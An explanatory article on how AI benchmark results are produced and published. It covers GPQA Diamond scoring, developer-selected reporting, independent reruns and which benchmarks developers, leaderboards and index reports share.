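# Concentration of reported AI results on a few benchmarks, and its effects on measured progress

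## How benchmark results are produced and published

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. When a developer such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new model, it publishes the model's scores on a selection of benchmarks, usually beside the scores of competing models. Other organisations run some of the same tests and rank the models on leaderboards, and periodic surveys of the field, such as Stanford University's AI Index, gather the results into charts. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) argues that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where researchers and the public learn what the best models can do.

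Some tests appear in many publications, which raises the questions of which tests recur, how much the published sources overlap, how the recurrence affects measured progress, and whether it rewards models that guess when they don't know the answer. Measured progress is the rise in published scores over time, which need not match the rise in what models can do. The answers to these questions depend on how scores are produced and published. GPQA Diamond, one of the few tests in wide use among developers, is a convenient example of that process.

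### The questions and the scoring rule

Academic researchers designed GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", to contain science questions that a web search would not answer. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 multiple-choice questions. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the independent evaluator Vals AI, these are the questions on which experts agreed most and which no more than one in three non-experts answered correctly. In a typical question, the solver is given the lifetimes of two quantum states and must pick which of four possible energy gaps is wide enough to tell them apart. Looking up the terms doesn't help much, because the solver has to recall that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, estimate that uncertainty, and compare it with the four options.

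The test gives one point for the correct letter and zero for anything else, so a model that declines to answer because it is unsure scores the same as one that answers incorrectly. The usual prompt hardly allows abstaining, since it contains a request for "the single most likely answer choice". Random guessing scores about 25%, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The score also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Two models that each answer 180 of 198 questions correctly both score 90.9%, even if one gave low confidence for most of the 18 answers it got wrong and the other gave the same confidence for all 198.

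A public benchmark's authors choose its questions and answer key, and other people can inspect both. But questions that circulate on the web can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. A model trained on the answers may score well without being able to work them out.

### The developer's run

Evaluators run a model on a benchmark using a harness, which consists of the software, prompts and tools that connect the model to the questions. Vals AI's harness follows the original GPQA paper closely. It sends the model one question with its answer options, along with an instruction to reason step by step and end with a fixed sentence containing the letter of its answer. A text-matching rule then searches the output for that sentence, extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key.

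Answer formatting can affect a benchmark score more than anything else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. In its runs, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%, well below what random guessing would earn. All three models frequently failed to write answers in a format that the harness, the software that runs the test, could read. A score on this test therefore depends on both the model and the harness, so readers need to know both to interpret it.

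When a developer tests its own model, it controls the test setup, or harness, including how many attempts the model gets and how much randomness goes into each answer (a setting called temperature). Asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, for example, tends to raise the score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes a fairly plain setup for one of the company's systems, with one attempt per question, default sampling settings, and an average over several trials for the smaller benchmarks. For rival models, Google DeepMind mostly used the figures their developers had reported. This is reasonable in that each developer knows best how to run its own model, but it means that the columns of a comparison table can come from different harnesses, each controlled by a company that benefits from a high score.

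Developers run more tests on their models than they publish, and they can choose which results to publish after seeing all of them. Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that the highlighted benchmarks reflect a developer's full internal evaluation suite, though outsiders can't see that suite to check. They describe the published benchmarks as a subset curated for an outside audience. There is more direct evidence of selection in safety evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes automated and human evaluations that the company ran continuously during and after training, then gives results for "some of the internal safety evaluations". Only Google DeepMind knows how many it left out and how the model did on them.

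### The announcement and the model card

Developers publish their chosen scores in two documents. The first is the release announcement, which introduces the model to the public. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, which announced Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, cited a score of 91.9% on GPQA Diamond as a sign of "PhD-level reasoning" and referred readers to the evaluation methodology. The test has 198 questions, so this score corresponds to 182 correct answers.

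Developers choose everything in their announcements, including the axes of the graphs. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi listed nine benchmarks from the company's graphs in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The list included an internal OpenAI test but not GPQA Diamond. In most of the graphs, Anthropic's best models reached similar top scores at a much higher price, and thezvi thought OpenAI had picked the graphs partly to make that pattern stand out. This is a commentator's judgement and hard to prove. Readers cannot check results on an internal test by rerunning it, as they can with a public benchmark.

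The model card (some developers call it a system card) is longer and documents the model for people who will build on it or want to know its weaknesses. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Pro covers the kinds of data in the training set, the hardware, the model's knowledge cutoff date, known limitations such as hallucination, and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also shows that the new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on some automated safety checks. The company reports that its staff reviewed these losses by hand and found them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or not egregious. Baack and colleagues excluded model cards from their dataset because they wanted to study how developers advertise to the general public.

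The two documents overlap on the headline scores. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025) transcribes the card's results table from a leaked copy that has since gone offline. The table lists the same 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, compared with 88.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 86.4% for Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The card refers readers to another page for details of the method, so the post, the card and the methodology page all come from Google.

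### Reruns by outsiders

The first real check on a reported result comes when someone else runs the test. Epoch AI uses a single harness with the same documented settings for all models, and runs most of them on GPQA Diamond 16 times to average out random variation. It publishes the code that defines the test and a log of the models' answers, so readers can see how each answer was graded. The logs sit behind a CAPTCHA to keep automated crawlers from collecting the questions for training data. Epoch AI chooses which tests and models to run, but other organisations' reporting habits influence its choices. It started with GPQA Diamond because the test was convenient to run, not yet too easy, and already in frequent use.

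Rerunning a benchmark doesn't always reproduce the score a developer reports. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap, about 20 questions, to different evaluation settings. It cannot say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

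A gap of that size seems unusual. Epoch AI separately compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
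| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each of the eight differences by the standard error, which measures how far its own score might be off by chance. A result beyond about 2 in either direction would be statistically significant, and none went beyond 1. Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare.

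However, the standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so a developer could overstate its score by 3 points and still pass the test every time. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's. Excluding Mistral, whose figure came from a third party that the company had endorsed, the published scores are 1.1 points higher on average. The comparison is therefore evidence against gross inflation by these developers on this benchmark, but favourable settings may still have added about a point.

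Vals AI measured Gemini 3 Pro at 91.67%, less than one question below Google's figure of 91.9%. It measured GPT-5.1 at 86.62% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 81.63%, both a little lower than in Google's table, so Google had not understated its competitors' scores.

Rerunning a benchmark cannot detect contamination. If the answers were in a model's training data, the model will score just as well on Epoch AI's harness as on the developer's, and the close agreement will seem to confirm the developer's result.

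GPQA Diamond is also checked more than most benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of the results, 96.5% omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The collection must include many models that few people care to retest, so these percentages overstate the problem for flagship releases. They do show that the eight reassuring rows above come from the most heavily checked part of the field.

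Outside evaluators also combine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that gives each model a single score, computed from nine evaluations that the company runs itself under common settings. Developers quote such scores in their announcements. According to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*, Google launched the model in October 2026 with a score of 59 on the Artificial Analysis index among its headline claims. Google chose whether to show the score, though that doesn't make it wrong.

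### The chart in the index report

Index reports are the last stage in publishing benchmark results. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), charts GPQA Diamond accuracy by year. Accuracy reaches 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Stanford HAI chose the benchmark and the human baseline, and took the data from Epoch AI. The chart does not name the model that scored 93%, so readers who want to check the figure have to look it up in Epoch AI's data.

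Some scores in the report come from developers rather than outside evaluators. Stanford HAI draws on leaderboards, public repositories and company disclosures, and states that it assumes company-reported results are accurate. In the same chapter, it warns that independent tests have sometimes found models performing worse than their developers reported. There may be no practical alternative for a survey this broad, but a score from a developer's own test harness can appear in a university's report without anyone having rerun the test, and publication there makes the score look more independent.

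By the time a benchmark reaches this stage, it may be saturated, meaning that the top models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. On Vals AI's September 2026 leaderboard, the ten best models scored between 93.18% and 95.45% on GPQA Diamond, a spread of fewer than five questions. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models, and the current Artificial Analysis index excludes it. The line on Stanford HAI's chart can rise by at most seven more points, however capable the next models are.

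## Which benchmarks developers report

GPQA Diamond is one of a few benchmarks that appear in one release announcement after another. Many more appear only once or twice. Baack and colleagues documented this pattern by recording every benchmark they found in a year of announcements.

### A year of announcements

The researchers chose 11 developers based on their standing on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and a list of notable models in an earlier AI Index. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). For each of the developers' 139 model releases in 2025, the researchers read the main announcement and recorded the benchmarks by hand. The dataset leaves out model cards and research papers, so benchmarks reported only there are not counted. Twenty-seven of the releases came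 with no benchmarks.

Of the 231 benchmarks in the resulting dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, 146 (63.2%) were each reported by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmark selection is highly fragmented and that announcements allow only limited comparison between models. Some benchmarks are much more common, however. AIME 2025, a set of problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination for school students, appeared in 46.8% of releases. The frequencies then fall quickly, to 24.5% for the tenth most common benchmark and 16.0% for the fifteenth.

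These percentages can't be shares of all 139 releases, since no whole number out of 139 rounds to 16.0%. The only total up to 139 that fits all three percentages is 94, which makes the counts 44, 23 and 15 releases. Baack and colleagues treated different sizes of the same model as one release in their analysis, which probably explains the lower total. The sample's 94 open-weight releases (models whose parameters anyone can download) are unlikely to be the basis for the percentages, because AIME 2025 ranks only third among them.

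### The fifteen most popular tests

A simple count of releases would favour the habits of whichever developer releases the most models. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked benchmarks by a popularity score that also takes account of how many developers use them:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

A test that nine developers report in a total of 16 releases would score √(9 × 16) = 12. A test that one developer reports in 36 releases would score only √(1 × 36) = 6, although it appears more than twice as often. AIME 2025, with 44 releases, would score 22 if all 11 developers had reported it.

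The table gives the 15 highest-scoring benchmarks, with their ranks among Western and Chinese developers and among closed and open-weight models.

| Rank | Benchmark | What it tests | West | China | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
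| 4 | MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | MMMU | College-level questions with images | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| 7 | SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |
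| 11 | MATH | Maths problems | 11 | 12 | 24 | 11 |
| 11 | MMMLU | MMLU in other languages | 8 | 45 | 8 | 19 |
| 13 | Aider Polyglot | Programming in several languages | 10 | 20 | 8 | 22 |
| 13 | IF-Eval | Following instructions | 13 | 12 | 24 | 13 |
| 15 | HMMT 2025 | Competition maths | 20 | 11 | 18 | 13 |

AIME 2025 is the most frequently highlighted benchmark overall, though it doesn't rank first in either region. GPQA Diamond ranks first among Western developers and LiveCodeBench among Chinese developers, but each ranks lower in the other region. In their discussion, Baack and colleagues call GPQA Diamond the most frequently highlighted test, which contradicts their results. The regional rankings differ most for MMMU (2nd in the West, 30th in China) and MMMLU (8th in the West, 45th in China).

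The benchmarks reported for closed and open-weight models differ just as sharply. LiveCodeBench ranks first among open-weight models and 14th among closed ones. This split probably overlaps with the regional one, since the Chinese developers in the sample publish the weights of most of their models, and the published ranks don't separate the effect of region from that of access. Someone comparing a closed American model with an open Chinese one will find fewer tests in common than the overall ranking suggests.

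Chinese developers also seem to agree with one another on benchmarks more than Western developers do. Of the benchmarks that Chinese developers reported, 64.7% were reported by only one of them, compared with 70.3% for Western developers. This difference is stronger evidence of agreement than it looks, because the four Chinese developers had fewer chances to pick the same benchmark than the seven Western developers did.

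Developers who report the same test often disagree about what it measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the release announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and Alibaba has listed it under "post-training" or simply "text". xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Some of these differences are harmless, since solving a programming problem takes reasoning. But a reader who looks only at the category headings could mistake two scores on the same test for evidence of two different abilities.

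Baack and colleagues argue from such cases that benchmarks in announcements work less as standardised measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. The labels are good evidence for this. The benchmarks at the top of the ranking fit the argument less well, because a developer that cared only about its story would have little reason to report the same tests as its competitors and let readers see who did better.

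Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism of a benchmark does little to reduce its popularity. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published literature contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the test's mentions that year came after FutureHouse's estimate. Developers kept using the test, but the criticism may still have had an effect. Humanity's Last Exam was new in 2025 and still spreading, so most of its mentions would probably have come in the second half of the year anyway, and it might have spread faster without the criticism.

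### How a common core and a long tail can both be real

Reporting can look badly fragmented when measured by the share of tests with a single user, even if most scores are on shared tests. If ten developers each report the same five tests, plus three that nobody else uses, they report 35 different tests in total, and 30 of those (86%) have a single user. However, 50 of the 80 scores they publish (63%) are on the five shared tests. Any two of these developers can compare their models on five of their eight tests.

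The share of benchmarks with a single user describes a benchmark picked at random from the full list, while the share of mentions describes a score picked at random from the announcements, which is closer to what readers encounter. The share of benchmarks also depends heavily on how many developers a study includes. If ten more developers who behaved the same way joined the imaginary group, the share of benchmarks with a single user would rise to 92%, even though every developer would still report the same five shared benchmarks.

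The real announcements are less uniform than this, but they have the same shape. Six or more of the 11 developers reported 17 of the 231 benchmarks, so about 7% of the tests had a majority of developers behind them. The published counts also put limits on how the mentions divide up, assuming they all refer to the 94 merged releases:

| Group of benchmarks | Share of the 231 benchmarks | Share of all mentions |
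|---|---|---|
| The 15 most common | 6.5% | 27% to 47% |
| The 89 that appeared in one release | 38.5% | 6% to 10% |

The ranges are wide because Baack and colleagues give exact frequencies for only three of the top 15 benchmarks. The ranges still show that the long tail is far more prominent in a list of benchmarks than in the announcements themselves. On these figures, an average announcement contains 10 to 15 benchmarks, three to six of which are in the top 15. Developers do share a common core, but it is smaller than in the imaginary example, and two developers who each report five of the top 15 may not have picked the same five.

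The count also depends on what a study treats as one benchmark. Baack and colleagues list AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 separately, and do the same with MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU. Merging each family into one entry would make reporting in the same announcements look more concentrated.

Developers probably report the same core benchmarks partly because of how they build comparison tables. A developer that copies its rivals' published scores, as Google DeepMind mostly did, can only compare models on tests those rivals have already reported.

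The tail of rarely reported benchmarks probably has several causes. The dataset includes models that generate images, audio and video, and developers have little reason to report a maths score for an image generator. Also, 28.1% of the 231 benchmarks came out in 2025, and other developers had only a few weeks to start using one published in October.

Some developers also write their own tests. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used on its own models, including 10 from OpenAI. Just over half of the 36 date from 2025. They make up at most a quarter of the 146 tests used by only one developer. Other developers do adopt some of these company-made tests. For example, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, and developers in both regions now report it.

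Industry's share of benchmark authors appears to be growing more generally. Across all benchmarks in the dataset, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia, compared with 49.3% and 33.0% for benchmarks published in 2025. The shift is largest among benchmarks that Western developers reported, where industry's share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for 2025 benchmarks. Among benchmarks that Chinese developers reported, academia's share was also higher for 2025 benchmarks, at 45.4% compared with 42.8% overall.

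These figures count authors, so a benchmark with hundreds of them, such as Humanity's Last Exam, affects the figures as much as dozens of benchmarks with fewer authors. The figures also cover only benchmarks that developers chose to report. Their authors may differ from those of benchmarks in general, because developers may start reporting their own new benchmarks sooner than those from university groups.

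*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the technical reports of 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. The researchers collected 416 candidate benchmarks from these reports and kept 158, dropping those with results for fewer than three models and others that failed their checks. AIME 2025 appeared in the reports of 61 models, or 52%, close to the 46.8% of announcements that included it. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which also develops models, but that is unlikely to matter much for a count like this.

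An earlier study of academic papers, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled: The Life of a Dataset in Machine Learning Research* (Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster, 2021), found that most research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. Benchmarking-Cultures-25 covers a single year, so it cannot show whether commercial developers are doing the same.

### The AI Index's table of seven models

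Stanford HAI's 2026 index report states that almost all frontier developers report results on capability benchmarks like MMLU, GPQA, AIME and SWE-bench Verified, and describes these tests as "the shared standard for reporting model capability". The accompanying table shows which of nine capability benchmarks developers reported results on for each of seven models.

| Model | Benchmarks reported, out of nine |
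|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 |

That makes 36 ticks in 63 cells, or 57%. The four tests that Stanford HAI names have ticks in at most 22 of their 28 cells, or 79%, because Grok 4.1 has no ticks and Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large have only three each.

The "almost all" claim is accurate if it means only that developers reported several well-known tests, which six of the seven did, but not if it means that almost all of them reported the same four. The empty column for Grok 4.1 may reflect one sparse release more than xAI's general practice, since xAI reported LiveCodeBench scores for other models that year.

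The table is still much fuller than the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, in which the average top-15 benchmark appeared in between 23% and 37% of releases. One reason is that Stanford HAI looked at one prominent model per developer, while Baack and colleagues included minor and specialised releases. Stanford HAI also started from nine well-known tests, which excludes the many rarely reported benchmarks by design, and put MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU in a single row. Two models with a tick in that row may not have comparable scores, because one developer may have reported MMLU-Pro and the other MMMLU, the translated version.

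The count of reported benchmarks also depends on which documents are searched. In an audit of four Chinese releases, *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) looked for benchmarks in technical reports, model cards and platform documentation as well as release blogs. This wider search can find results that a count of announcements would miss.

The AI Index table shows how well flagship models cover a core set of tests that Stanford HAI had already chosen. The three American flagships each have results for eight of the nine tests. The table can't show how many other tests developers reported. A companion table on safety and responsible-AI tests is almost empty.

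### How the core changed in 2026

The benchmarks that developers report in common have changed considerably since 2025. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) checked important benchmarks for faulty questions. They chose the benchmarks from the release reports of five models that came out in March and April 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. They listed every benchmark in the headline tables, merged different names for the same test, and kept those that appeared in at least two of the five reports. They then removed duplicates and tests outside the scope of their audit.

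For a manual check of their results, they drew on 12 of these frontier benchmarks, which they list by name:

| Type of task | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and command-line work | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench 2 |
| Using computers, tools and the web | OSWorld-Verified, Toolathlon, τ²-Bench (Telecom), BrowseComp |
| Professional work | GDPval, Finance Agent v1.1 |
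| Exam-style questions | Humanity's Last Exam, IMO-AnswerBench, MMMU-Pro |

Only SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam were in the top 15 for 2025. GPQA Diamond and AIME problems are also in the audited collection. They almost certainly came from the release reports too, because the collection's only other source was papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and both tests are older than that. Even with these additions, the list has shifted from answering questions towards carrying out tasks. Baack and colleagues saw this shift beginning in 2025, when maths, coding and general knowledge tests became less common in announcements and tests of agents (models that use tools to complete tasks over many steps) became more common.

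Wang and colleagues assume that a benchmark matters if several developers "independently chose" it. The choices are probably not independent, since developers watch one another's announcements and want their scores to be comparable. The threshold of two reports out of five is also low, since a benchmark can meet it even if most of the developers did not report it.

SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software-engineering tasks, first appeared in September 2025. By April 2026, all five of these developers had reported results on it, according to a list of sources in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The list also includes the release posts for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. A new benchmark can therefore become standard among leading developers in about seven months.

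The strongest models seem to move to newer tests first. Zhu and colleagues measured this by giving each model a capability score, based mainly on how often it beat other models, with a small adjustment for how many benchmarks it had taken. To keep a benchmark from influencing its own rating, they left its results out of the capability scores used to assess it. They added up the scores of the models that reported the benchmark, divided by the total for all 117 models, and took the square root. Squaring their published figures gives the share of total capability held by the models that reported each benchmark, which can be compared with the share of models that reported it.

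| Benchmark | Models reporting it | Share of models | Share of total capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61 | 52% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 48% | 59% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 40% | 33% |
| BrowseComp | 36 | 31% | 42% |
| SimpleQA | 27 | 23% | 20% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 9% | 4% |

Developers report AIME 2025 equally often for strong and weak models, so its two percentages match. They report Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, more often for strong models, and MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, an older set of school maths problems, more often for weak ones. Counting every model equally therefore makes the core set of benchmarks look older than the set the leading developers use.

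By August 2026, frontier developers had stopped reporting some of the older tests in their releases. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected published scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and compared them with those of Indian models. The table gives the best score they found in each group.

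| Benchmark | Rank in 2025 announcements | Four frontier models | Indian models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | Not reported | 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | 11 (as MATH) | Not reported | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 91.6 | 81.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 94.1 | 78.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 9 | 64.7 | 11.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Outside the top 15 | 92.5 | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Outside the top 15 | 30.2 | Not reported |

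None of the four frontier developers reported MMLU or MATH-500, while the Indian company Sarvam AI reported both and scored highly. In the 2025 rankings, MMLU was already only the 35th most popular test among closed models, though it ranked first among fully open-source models and sixth among open-weight models. Frontier developers had largely stopped reporting it while others continued, so a test can look standard or obsolete depending on whose announcements one reads.

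A score in the frontier column means that at least one of the four developers, but not necessarily all, reported the test. Agarwal and Jain list the lack of a common set of benchmarks across developers as an obstacle to comparison.

Two more of the 2025 core benchmarks are becoming less prominent. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified in its internal evaluations, though at least two of the five reports from spring 2026 still cited it. GPQA Diamond featured in Google's announcement of Gemini 3 Pro, but a year later it was missing from the launch graphs that thezvi listed for GPT-6.2 Astra. One set of graphs is weak evidence of a trend, though, and OpenAI may still publish a score elsewhere.

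## How leaderboards and index reports overlap

Leaderboards and index reports overlap when they include the same tests. When their tests differ but the same models tend to do well on them, a second source adds less information than its list of tests suggests. Shared tests are easy to find by comparing lists, but redundancy (how well the score on one benchmark predicts the score on another) can only be measured from the scores.

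### Two leaderboards in 2025

In mid-2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which examined how influential tests grade responses such as "I don't know". To find influential tests, they looked at popular leaderboards. HELM Capabilities, the main leaderboard of Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models project, had five tests. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for open models, had six.

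| Only in HELM Capabilities | In both | Only in the Open LLM Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied tasks) |
| WildBench (real user requests) | GPQA | MATH, hardest level (competition maths) |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | MuSR (multi-step reasoning) |

The three shared tests make up 60% of HELM's list, 50% of Hugging Face's list, and 38% (three of eight) of the distinct tests across both lists. Kalai and colleagues give the overlap as 50%, using the longer list as the base. The 38% figure is the easiest to compare with other pairs of sources because it doesn't depend on which list is used as the base.

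In all three percentages, Omni-MATH and MATH count as separate tests, although both consist of competition maths problems. Counting them as one test raises the overlap to 80% of HELM's list, 67% of Hugging Face's and 57% of the combined list. Because the lists are so short, one decision about which tests are the same can change the result by 20 percentage points.

HELM and Hugging Face both considered how widely a test was used when choosing their benchmarks. HELM also considered a test's age, its clarity and whether top models had saturated it. Because both favoured popular tests, they were likely to pick some of the same ones, so the overlap is weak evidence that MMLU-Pro or GPQA is an especially good test.

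Kalai and colleagues added two tests that have their own influential leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of ten. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index included results on six of the ten: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, WildBench, MATH, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The AI Index also covered many other tests, so these six didn't make up 60% of it. A high count was likely because the researchers had picked the ten for their influence.

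Hugging Face stopped updating the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025, so the two lists in the comparison no longer compete for readers' attention.

### What the main sources contain now

The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 report has sections on 31 tests, not counting robotics and the boxed features. The source lines under its charts show where the scores came from.

| Where Stanford HAI got the scores | Number of tests | Tests |
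|---|---|---|
| The test's own leaderboard or website | 18 | MMLU-Pro, Text Arena, Vision Arena, Berkeley Function Calling, MTEB, MVBench, Video-MMMU, Video-Bench, VBench-2.0, ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, MathArena, WebArena, MLE-bench, Cybench, τ-bench |
| Vals AI | 8 | MMMU, Vibe Code Bench, TaxEval, MortgageTax, CorpFin, Finance Agent, CaseLaw, LegalBench |
| Epoch AI | 3 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, OSWorld |
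| Princeton University | 1 | GAIA |
| A research paper | 1 | PlanBench |

Two outside evaluators, Vals AI and Epoch AI, supplied the scores for 11 of the 31 tests, and Vals AI supplied those for all six finance and law tests. A source line identifies who published a score, but the publisher may not have run the model. Leaderboard operators can run every model themselves or accept results from others, and the chapter often doesn't make clear which they did.

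The chapter relies even more on a single source for its broad comparisons. Stanford HAI uses ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt, to compare closed with open models, American with Chinese models, and the leading companies with one another. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers may have gained an advantage on Arena by testing model variants privately. If that distorted the ratings, it could have distorted all three comparisons.

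Few of the ten tests from 2025 are still prominent in the newest sources. The table compares them with the tests in the 2026 chapter and in version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Test | HELM Capabilities | Open LLM Leaderboard | AI Index 2025 | AI Index 2026, technical chapter | Artificial Analysis v5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
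| IFEval | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Omni-MATH | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| WildBench | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| MATH | No | Yes | Yes | Summary chart only | No |
| MuSR | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| SWE-bench | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | No | Yes | Yes | As HLE-Diamond |

The Artificial Analysis index contains none of the eight tests from the two 2025 leaderboards. Its nine components are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0, AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science and the hard subset of CritPt. They fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each with a quarter of the total weight.

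Artificial Analysis and Stanford HAI's chapter share two families of tests, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, but use different versions of them. This is partly due to timing, since the chapter describes early 2026 and Artificial Analysis did not switch from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0 until that September.

In the same update, Artificial Analysis increased the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, partly to make the index harder to game. AutomationBench, for example, uses questions that Artificial Analysis and the software company Zapier keep private. Private tests reduce overlap because other evaluators can't run them. Keeping the questions private makes them harder for developers to train on, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

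Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for professions, which overlap heavily with its main index. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, AA-Briefcase makes up 30% of the Finance & Accounting Index, and business questions from AA-Omniscience make up another 25%. If a model does well on both this index and the main one, the two results come partly from the same tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines far more benchmarks, currently 41, and Epoch AI adds new ones over time. They include GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, which also appear in Stanford HAI's chapter. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, they also include old tests such as GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande. Today's best models would score near the maximum on these tests, but Epoch AI needs the tests to place older models on the same scale as new ones.

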